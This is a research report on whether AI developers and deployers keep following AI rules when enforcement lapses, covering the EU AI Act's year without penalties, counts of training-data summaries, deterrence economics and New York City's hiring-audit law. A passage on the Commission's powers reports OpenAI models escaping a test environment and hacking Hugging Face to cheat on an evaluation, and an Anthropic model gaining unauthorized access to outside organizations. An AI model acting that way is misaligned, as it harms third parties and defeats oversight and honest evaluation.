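# Does compliance with AI safety rules survive when monitoring visibly lapses?

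## What counts as a lapse in oversight, and how one can test compliance

Laws on artificial intelligence place duties on developers, which build AI models and systems (EU law calls them providers), and on deployers, which use those systems in their own work, as an employer does when it screens job applicants with bought software. Regulators try to make both comply through monitoring (finding out whether anyone breaks a rule) and enforcement (acting on the findings with orders, fines or bans). Either can stop while the rule stays in force, for example because of a budget dispute or because the legislature set a later date for the penalties. The question is whether developers and deployers keep complying when they can see that this has happened.

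Compliance often doesn't last long once monitoring visibly lapses, judging by the fields where researchers have measured such lapses well. Particulate pollution from US coal plants ran 15% to 20% above its usual level while federal inspectors were on furlough in the winter of 2018–19, as the researchers reported in The Invading Sea (2025). The evidence for AI rules is indirect, because the rules are young and there is no known case in which a regulator suspended established enforcement of one and later restored it. The available evidence comes from a handful of AI rules whose enforcement was missing, weak or late, and from much better measurements in pollution control, food markets, hospitals and roads.

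### What the duties are and who owes them

Much of the detail comes from the European Union's AI Act, whose duties have taken effect in stages since February 2025. Every developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks, such as a model behind a chatbot) must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Under *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers of the most advanced models must also test their models, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce large-scale risks. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

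Deployers' duties are more routine. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep logs for at least six months, report incidents and tell people when an AI-assisted decision affects them. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias.

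Some of these duties are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone with a browser can see that a training-content summary is missing. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer tested its model seriously, or whether a recruiter actually looked at the applicants the software rejected, unless a regulator demands the files or an employee talks. A regulator's absence therefore probably matters more for the duties that are hard to check.

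### Four things that can lapse

Sometimes the legal duty lapses rather than the monitoring. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An employer that ignores those rules before they apply breaks no law, so its conduct is not evidence about compliance.

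Monitoring can lapse while the rules still apply, or it can be weak from the start. Days before the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National authorities, which supervise most deployers, were further behind. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their contact points for market surveillance, though the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Reports from outside can keep information coming in when few officials are looking for it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool for the public, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies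 that build on someone else's model.

A regulator may also watch without the power to punish. In the EU, for example, the most advanced developers had to comply from 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers.

A regulator may also have the power to act but lack the will to use it. This lapse is the hardest to see from outside, because firms can only infer it from what officials do. The Commission describes technical dialogues with developers as its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases in which talking is not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Occasionally a regulator announces the lapse. *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (Zhang,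 Li and Khanna, 2020) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), after several hurricanes, waived some requirements in the stricken regions and also issued "no action assurances". Unlike the waivers, which removed a duty, the assurances left the duty in place and promised that nobody would act on a breach.

### The deterrence model

Economists usually treat compliance as a decision about costs, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. Zhang and colleagues use a compact version. A firm chooses its level of effort $x$ so as to minimise

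$$(1-p(x))\,m\,f + g(x).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the firm is in compliance, $m$ the chance of an inspection, $f$ the penalty if the inspector finds a violation, and $g(x)$ the cost of the effort. The first term is therefore the fine the firm should expect and the second is what it spends to avoid it. More effort makes compliance likelier, but each further unit helps less and costs more. The best choice $x^*$ satisfies

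$$m f\,p'(x^*) = g'(x^*),$$

which means that the firm adds effort until the last unit costs exactly as much as it saves in expected fines. If $m$ falls, the saving shrinks at every level of effort and the firm cuts back.

An example with invented figures shows how sharply compliance can change. Suppose a duty is all-or-nothing and costs €200,000 to fulfil, and the fine for ignoring it is €15 million. With a 2% chance of inspection, the expected fine is €300,000, so complying is cheaper. At 1%, the expected fine is €150,000, and the firm saves €50,000 by ignoring the rule. The tipping point is about 1.3%. Halving inspections may therefore leave the firm's compliance unchanged or end it entirely, depending on whether the chance of inspection stays above that point.

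The €15 million figure comes from EU law. The European Commission's *Article 101* summary gives the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, and the expected fine would equal the €200,000 cost of compliance at an inspection chance of one in 1,500. In theory, then, a very large fine can deter violations even with very few inspectors, but without a fine, even frequent inspections give the company no comparable financial reason to comply.

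The chance of being caught deters crime far more than the severity of the punishment, according to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a digest from the research arm of the US Department of Justice, so real offenders do not simply multiply the two. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, narrows this to the chance of apprehension. One reason NIJ gives is that criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes, which does not fit a company with a legal department well. Among US pulp and paper mills, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one more fine improved compliance substantially more than one more inspection, while non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Larger fines seem to improve compliance only modestly. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the EPA by Shimshack (2007), cites Stafford's finding that a 10- to 20-fold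 rise in potential penalties cut hazardous-waste violations by about 15%. If AI developers behave like paper mills, dialogue not backed by fines should do little to improve compliance, and a high statutory maximum that nobody has ever paid may not do much more.

The model assumes that firms know $m$, take $m$ and $f$ as given, and cannot change their technology in the short run. A real lapse can break these assumptions. In practice, firms respond to what they believe $m$ is. A violation today may also be discovered later. If the regulator can review old files when it returns, the relevant $m$ never drops to zero during its absence. But if a deployer keeps its logs for only the required six months, evidence of violations early in a longer lapse could be gone by then.

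### Deterrence, habit and time

In the model, the firm solves the problem afresh each day, regardless of what happened before. Actual compliance may depend on the past, and researchers distinguish several ways this can happen.

In general deterrence, firms that have not been punished comply because they expect regulators to catch and punish violations. In specific deterrence, a firm complies because it has itself been inspected or penalized. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed the US evidence on pollution and found both effects to be substantial. Residual deterrence, a concept the criminologist Lawrence Sherman developed for policing, is the part of either effect that remains after the enforcement stops. In habit persistence, people keep complying out of routine or because it is the norm where they work, whatever the chance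 of being caught. Recovery is how quickly, and to what final level, compliance returns once oversight resumes.

Each of these, taken alone, would leave a different trace in the data.

| | First day of a visible lapse | After some months | After oversight returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General deterrence | Compliance drops as soon as firms notice | It stays low, and slower firms join in | It rises once firms believe in the threat again, perhaps only after a first fine |
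| Specific deterrence | Firms with a past penalty hold out better than the rest | Their lead shrinks as the memory loses relevance | New inspections work firm by firm |
| Residual deterrence | Little change | Compliance slides gradually | A short lapse leaves little to recover |
| Habit persistence | No change | No change, unless staff or routines turn over | Nothing to recover; if the routine has broken down, rebuilding it is slow |

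Residual deterrence and habit can both sustain compliance at first, but they should respond differently to news of a lapse. Compliance driven by fear should fade as a firm learns that nobody is checking, whereas habitual compliance should continue. A firm that has not yet noticed the lapse behaves exactly like one that still fears the regulator, so a publicly announced lapse is more informative. Compliance can also persist because its cost is already sunk. For example, a training-content summary that a developer has already published stays online for free, so its presence is not evidence of either fear of the regulator or commitment to the rules. Duties that cost money again with every new model or every month of operation are better tests.

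How long residual deterrence lasts varies widely. In the paper mills, a fine cut violations across the whole state by about 67% in the following year and by about 27% in the year after that. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that paid, which Shimshack takes as a sign that plants regularly revise their view of the regulator. Because the regulators remained in place, these figures show how the effect of a single fine fades and may overstate the deterrence that would survive a complete lapse. Taxpayers in the same review adjusted to new audit levels over two to three years. The effect of police patrols is far shorter. In *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, Barnes, Williams and colleagues randomly assigned patrols among 15 crime hot spots over 248 days and found that a police absence of four days got the most out of earlier patrols. *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots*,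 a 2012 follow-up of an experiment in Philadelphia, found no residual deterrence at all. What firms can observe should also matter. In a theoretical model by Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, offenders who see the regulator's detection record adjust to it continuously.

### Other reasons to comply

Firms have reasons to comply besides avoiding fines. Customers may insist on documentation, injured people may sue, investors may sell, employees may object or leave, and some managers think the rule is right. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a survey that draws on pollution, safety and tax research, concludes that deterrence matters but cannot explain all of the behaviour in the data. Pargal and Wheeler found that factories' water pollution in Indonesia varied strongly with the income and education of nearby residents,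 even when formal pollution rules were largely absent.

If the firm in the invented example would also lose €60,000 in business by ignoring the €200,000 duty, violating would cost it an expected €210,000 at a 1% chance of inspection, so it would still comply. A competitor whose customers do not care about compliance would stop complying. A lapse can therefore lead some firms in an industry to stop complying while others continue, and an average over all firms may hide this difference.

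These motives can't be relied on to last once the regulator leaves. Every study in Shimshack's review that compared regulation with other influences found regulation to be the strongest single one. The motives also depend partly on enforcement. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 US firms, and 63% had taken some environmental action after hearing of a penalty against another firm. Few managers in the accompanying interviews had rushed to fix the same fault, but many said the news had focused their attention or changed their longer-term motivation. The researchers concluded that a fine on another firm works more as a reminder and a reassurance than as a threat, so a long lapse in oversight would remove the reminders too.

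### What a good test needs

Because regulators rarely suspend oversight at random, most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, which are events outside the researchers' control that change one condition and allow a comparison similar to an experiment. Whether such an event can answer the question depends on four things.

Testing compliance during a lapse requires a baseline record of compliance under working oversight. Without one, low compliance during the lapse may have predated it. AI rules meet this requirement least well. Where a duty took effect without penalties, there is no earlier enforced period, and the best substitute is to compare compliance before and after penalties begin.

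The lapse must not result from the behaviour under study. Inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble, so a naive comparison finds more violations where there are more inspections, which makes inspections look useless or even harmful. Similarly, when a regulator stops visiting firms with clean records, compliance stays high for reasons unrelated to the lapse. A lapse caused by a legislature's budget fight is better for testing compliance, because the fight has nothing to do with how any particular firm behaves.

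The measure of compliance has to keep working when oversight lapses. If violations are counted only when an inspector records them, they disappear from the statistics when inspections stop. Self-reports have a similar weakness. Stafford found that serious hazardous-waste violations fell in US states that spent more on the environment while record-keeping violations rose, and Shimshack points out that some firms may merely have stopped reporting their own violations. A drop in AI incident reports would be just as ambiguous. Satellites, hidden observers and public documents are more reliable sources.

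Finally, data collection must continue after oversight resumes, both to measure whether compliance recovers and to help check whether the lapse caused the drop. If compliance fell for an unrelated and lasting reason, it will not recover when the inspectors return.

Many researchers estimate the size of the effect with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by the lapse with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. In a hypothetical example, if the share of violators rises from 10% to 16% where oversight lapsed and from 10% to 12% where it continued, the estimated effect of the lapse is four percentage points. This estimate is sound only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the lapse. Researchers try to support that assumption by comparing the groups' trends before the lapse.

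When oversight lapses across a whole country, researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. They have to use a substitute, such as the same firms in earlier years, so their estimate also includes the effects of anything else that was unusual about the year of the lapse.

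## The European Union's year of AI duties without penalties

For a year from 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose AI models had duties under the EU's AI Act that nobody could punish them for ignoring. The law set the date penalties would begin, so every developer knew how long this would last. One duty was to publish a summary of each model's training content, and outsiders can check whether a summary exists. Five months in, researchers could find only five summaries. They had found 39 by the week after penalties began and 80 by early December 2026. But the list of models without a summary grew just as fast, so the share with one stayed at roughly two-thirds.

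### Which duties applied, and from when

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. The dates below follow WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| Date | What begins to apply | Can anyone enforce it from that date? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties for general-purpose models new to the EU market | No |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over those developers, and new labelling rules for chatbots and AI-generated content | Yes |
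| 2 August 2027 | The same developers' duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems, after a postponement | Yes |

Monitoring continued in the first year. According to EUbusiness, the Commission promised that its AI Office would work closely with developers and help them comply, particularly those that had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office could engage with developers only informally until August 2026, and could compel them after that. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, calls the Office's approach during the first year very cooperative.

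Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer for breaking the rules, withholding access to a model or giving inaccurate answers. The procedural rules for tests and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They give developers access to the file and a chance to respond in writing to preliminary findings, so a fine in the first few weeks was unlikely.

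The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules, which contain deployers' main duties. Because it delayed the duties themselves and not just their enforcement, Europe's year without penalties provides almost no evidence about deployers. Some deployers did acquire new duties in August 2026, such as disclosing deepfakes, but these were enforceable from the day they began. The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models, though developers who saw the high-risk deadline move may still have hoped that theirs would too.

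### A duty that outsiders can check

The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a form that the AI Office released in July 2025, weeks before the duty began. For each type of data, such as text or images, the developer ticks one of three size bands, according to *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* by Maynard, who keeps a small public database of the summaries. The top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only 3 billion parameters fall into it. The developer also states whether the data came from public datasets, commercial licences, other private sources, its own web crawlers, its users or AI systems, and names the crawlers and the main websites they collected from. The summaries are meant partly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights,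 according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Each new model needs its own summary, unless it is a close derivative of a model that already has one, so with most major releases a developer decides again whether to comply. Filling in the form takes little work, since small research teams have managed it. The bigger drawback is probably what the form reveals. Developers used to disclose more about their data and became secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability, according to Dick Blankvoort, Harshvardhan Pandit and Maximilian Gahntz in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). In the deterrence model, a developer that expects a copyright lawsuit would count that risk as part of the cost of complying.

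Maynard points out that nobody outside the company verifies the answers in the summaries. This is a large weakness in using them to measure compliance, because a count of summaries shows only that the documents exist.

### What researchers found

The best counts come from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, whose researchers search for summaries and grade each one from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes both scales. Transparency means that the information is clear, complete and detailed enough, and usefulness means that somebody with a legal interest, such as an author, could act on it. The researchers had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, after what they call an exhaustive search.

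OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, and Google and Mistral released Gemini 3 and the Mistral 3 models before mid-December. None of the three companies had published anything close to the required summary, according to *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from Open Future, a group that campaigns for openness. The document accompanying GPT-5 described the training data in one sentence. All three companies had signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to the summary. In January the Commission was also questioning whether the leading developers' vague disclosures complied, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

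Only four developers had published summaries by March 2026, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, published one for its SmolLM3 model, and the Swiss AI Initiative published one for Apertus, which received the top marks. Of the first five summaries, only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. The developers with the largest legal teams were thus among the last to comply, so the difficulty of the form is unlikely to explain the delay.

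Large developers began publishing summaries before the penalties started. Shortly before August 2026, Maynard had collected summaries for 11 models from seven developers, by then including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were still missing. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the next count, was published on 7 August and includes summaries from all three. The December figures come from the running list in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

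| Date of count | Summaries found | Summaries missing | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | Unknown |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 39 of 59, or 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 80 of 126, or 63% |

The share in January must have been much lower than in August. Five models had summaries, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the four Mistral 3 models on Mistral's current list did not. Counting only these models gives a share of 5 in 11, or 45%. Other models from that autumn, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Sora 2, also had no summary, so the actual share was lower still. Most of the improvement therefore came between January and the first week of August. In the four months after that, when the Commission could impose fines, the number of summaries doubled but the share did not rise.

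Many of the summaries are poor. In August the average grade was about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and the AI Accountability Lab concluded that most developers were treating the requirement as a formality. Many developers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version. No developer named the websites it had crawled, although the form asks for them.

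The grades in December followed the same pattern. Of the 64 summaries the AI Accountability Lab had graded by then, 15 earned a B or better for transparency. Most of those came from small, open or European developers such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+ for usefulness, and Google's two got a C.

Chinese developers were the last to publish summaries. In August the lab found only one, from MiniMax. By December its list also included DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The lab lists no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, either with or without summaries. If their models are on the EU market and subject to the duty, the true share is lower than 63%.

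### Did the lack of penalties cause the delay?

Open Future suspected that the companies were delaying until August 2026, each waiting for another to publish the first full summary. Blankvoort and his co-authors also presumed that developers were exploiting the year without enforcement. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses about motives by people who want more disclosure.

The deterrence model gives a sharper prediction. Suppose a published summary costs a developer $c$ for every month it is online, through lawsuits it encourages or secrets it gives away, and that once penalties begin, each month without a summary carries an expected fine of $mf$, where $m$ is now the monthly chance that the Commission acts and $f$ is the fine. Waiting a month saves $c$ without risking a fine until penalties begin, after which it also costs $mf$ on average. A developer that cares only about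 money would publish on the last day before penalties begin if $mf > c$, and would not publish at all if $mf < c$.

Some of the evidence fits the model. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI seem to have published within weeks of the deadline, and about a third of the models on the lab's list had no summary even after it. But Google, Meta and OpenAI published somewhat earlier than predicted, perhaps because their lawyers wanted time to spare or because they were releasing a new AI model anyway. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative published when they had nothing to fear. For them $c$ may be close to zero, or even negative, since openness is part of what they offer.

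This also shows why the year differs from an ordinary lapse in oversight. A firm whose inspectors have stopped coming usually doesn't know when they will be back, so it has some reason to stay in compliance. Here the return date was public, so compliance may have been lower in the first months, and higher in the last, than in a lapse of unknown length. One open-source developer prepared for the date by withdrawing two image generators it owned, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements in 2026, according to a message quoted in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026).

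Some developers without a summary may not owe one yet, as Maynard points out, because models that were on the market before August 2025 don't need one until August 2027. This doesn't excuse the leading developers, which have released newer models. Maynard's example of a missing summary is Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship in the summer of 2026, and the Mistral 3 models came out in December 2025. The August count of missing summaries already excluded models whose deadline is in 2027.

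Better searching explains an unknown part of the rise. The EU keeps no register of summaries, and developers publish them in different places and formats. The AI Accountability Lab found the summaries from Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident, on pages separate from the models' other documentation. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. Some of the 39 summaries may have been online for weeks or months before the lab found them. Publication dates would settle this, but the lab's counts show only how many summaries it had found by a given date.

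The flat share after August is also less certain than it looks, because what counts as one model is debatable. Google covers whole families of models with one document. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it may not need a second one if Sol is built on Luna and does not differ much from it. In August the lab announced that it would treat such cases as separate models in future. Some of the increase from 20 missing summaries to 46 may therefore come from stricter counting, in which case the share could have risen.

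Including exempt models, by contrast, raises the publication rate. The 80 summaries found by December include ten for Phi models that Microsoft released before August 2025 and that need no summary until 2027, while the list of missing summaries contains only models that the lab believes must have one. Without those ten, the count is 70 of 116, or 60%. Because the lab's lists leave out exempt models that have no summary, they can't be used to estimate how often developers publish without a duty to do so, which would have been a useful comparison.

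Anthropic and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators, seem to have started publishing summaries for new models without going back to the ones they released while nobody could fine them. Anthropic has no summary for six models from Claude Opus 4.1 to the 4.6 generation, but it has one for every listed model from Opus 4.7 on. Black Forest Labs has one for FLUX.3 and none for four versions of FLUX.2. Google is less consistent, with 14 of the 46 missing summaries, including one for the recent Gemini 3.7 Flash.

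The result depends even more on how much detail counts as "sufficient". Open Future had complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office's form accepts broad ranges where the group had proposed precise figures, so even a correctly completed form discloses less than critics want. Euractiv, in a 7 August article on the AI Accountability Lab's findings, described AI labs as at odds with the EU over "half-hearted" disclosures. If a summary had to earn at least a C on both of the Accountability Lab's scales, only 37 models would pass in December. That is 34% of the 110 models that either had a grade or had no summary, about half the headline share. However, the grades are not a legal test, and a court might accept a summary that the Accountability Lab marks down.

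The absence of penalties probably explains much of the delay among large developers. They had the means to comply and had promised to do so in the Code of Practice, yet most published only as the deadline approached or after it. There was no earlier period with penalties for comparison, so it is impossible to say how much of the delay their absence explains.

### Smaller developers on Hugging Face

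The lab's lists mostly cover well-known models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues studied a much larger and more obscure group, the models, datasets and demonstration apps on Hugging Face. They collected every public repository created up to 2 September 2026, a month after penalties began, and searched the descriptions, discussions and change notes for references to the AI Act. Two people sorted the matches by hand and agreed on 96% before discussing the rest.

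Of more than 4.2 million descriptions, 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act. About four in five of these mentions were statements about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two long. Some owners declared that their model complied, and others told users that compliance was the users' job. Few explained how they had met a requirement. Nine descriptions argued that the Act did not apply. One of them relied on a computing-power threshold that appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

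The figure of 0.033% is not a compliance rate, because most of these repositories are not general-purpose models and a developer can meet the duties without naming the law. The search would miss, for example, a training-content summary that never mentions the Act. Developers of free open-source models without large-scale risks are also exempt from some of the paperwork, though they still need a copyright policy and a summary. The study does show that very few people on the largest platform for sharing models wrote about the law, even a month after fines became possible. The researchers contrast this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, where they say compliance reporting is common. Deterrence would predict this contrast, since the GDPR has had penalties for years, but companies have also had much longer to learn its requirements.

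The study also gives a rough idea of how well users can replace an absent regulator. Of 41 discussions about the Act, 15 alleged a violation, and a single user opened ten of those. Other users reported that person as spam in three of the ten, and repository owners hid two. Everyone else opened only five complaints, on a platform with more than a million discussions.

### What the Commission did with its powers

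The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had acted that week, which agrees with Mätzler's date. Some accounts date the requests to 1 September, when reports such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) spread the news.

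The Commission made two kinds of requests. In the first, it asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not send these questions to every such developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

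For the second track, on copyright, the Commission chose more than 30 developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Some companies had therefore ignored the Commission's requests while it had no power to fine them. This is more direct evidence than the counts of summaries, because these companies can't say they overlooked the rule. It also agrees with Shimshack and Ward's finding that sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect at US paper mills.

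A formal request is harder to ignore because, if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent appeared on the lab's list between August and December, which is consistent with the letters having had an effect. But the Commission did not publish the list of recipients, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, so outsiders cannot compare the companies that received a letter with those that didn't.

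The Commission also took a tougher tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was responding to a series of incidents with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In July, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on an evaluation, according to Stan. This happened only days before the new powers began, so any improvement in developers' security since August could be a reaction to the incident, the powers or both.

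In October Virkkunen said publicly that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The topics match the safety questions from August, so these may be the same requests. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office had judged them insufficient. The Office was asking about the attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

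It is unclear whether the companies broke any duty in these cases. Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not cover such activity. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. If Scannell is right, the incidents reveal little about compliance without penalties because, as with the postponed high-risk rules, no duty applied. If the official is right, they concern the developers' most serious duty, which outsiders can hardly check. Independent experts who advise the Commission warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported.

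Only about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff deal with AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission says the Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser from Oxford. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access alone may not be enough. Developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices that would make them visible without dictating them.

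In early December the AI Office was still investigating the summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab. A developer that leaves a summary unpublished for months and hears nothing may conclude that the risk is small, much as taxpayers adjust to a lower rate of audits. A first fine would give all developers, including those not under investigation, an estimate of $mf$, which they have so far had to guess.

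## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen applicants with certain software to publish a yearly audit of that software for racial and sex bias. The city has hardly enforced this rule, and few employers visibly follow it. When 155 students checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement officially began, they found audit reports from only 18. That number is hard to interpret, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a company uses a tool that the law covers. Most employers rent these tools from software vendors, so this case, unlike the EU's, is about companies that use AI made by others.

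### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and name the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Employment agencies have the same duties, but vendors have none, even though they build most of the tools and often hold the data that an auditor needs.

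The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Dividing each share by that of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty under this law, though an applicant may be able to use that ratio as evidence in a lawsuit under another law.

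The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so a full year of use could cost an employer up to $546,500. Failures to notify applicants are separate violations and would add to that total.

The law was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2023, but the city did not finish the detailed rules until April. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, which also explains how to file a complaint. Researchers started counting audits only after that date, so their counts cannot show whether employers reacted to the start of enforcement.

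### Why a missing report does not prove a violation

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how the students, acting as job seekers, looked for each employer's audit report and its notice to applicants. They found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices for 13 (3.3%).

The researchers list seven reasons why the documents might be missing. The employer may not use a hiring tool at all, or may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law. It may have emailed the notice to applicants, or posted the documents somewhere hard to find. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and decided to hide the results. The last three would be violations if the employer was using a covered tool in the meantime, but the public can't tell whether an employer has broken the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

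Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a software score, their experience and their education. The law covers the tool if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but probably not if each counts for a third. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt.

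This uncertainty has a huge effect on the compliance rate. If a share $s$ of the 391 employers used covered tools, and the 18 with audit reports were all among them, the rate was

$$\frac{18}{391\,s} \approx \frac{4.6\%}{s}.$$

If every employer used a covered tool, only 4.6% complied with the duty to publish. If a tenth did, 46% complied, and if only the 18 that published did, all complied. Surveys cited in *Null Compliance* suggest that AI hiring software is widespread, so a rate near 100% is implausible. But the researchers knew of no reliable figure for how many employers use such tools, let alone how many use them in ways the law covers.

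Some employers seem to have responded to the law by giving up the tools, "even in the absence of enforcement", according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. These employers break no rule by publishing no audit, but a count of audit reports can't distinguish them from employers that ignore the law. If they were worried only about fines, they would have had little reason to change, so fear of discrimination lawsuits or bad publicity may better explain their caution.

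### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) compiled the largest collection of audits in *Auditing the Audits*. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The contrast probably exaggerates the gap, because such software often, but not always, includes automated scoring, and the law covers only some uses of a score.

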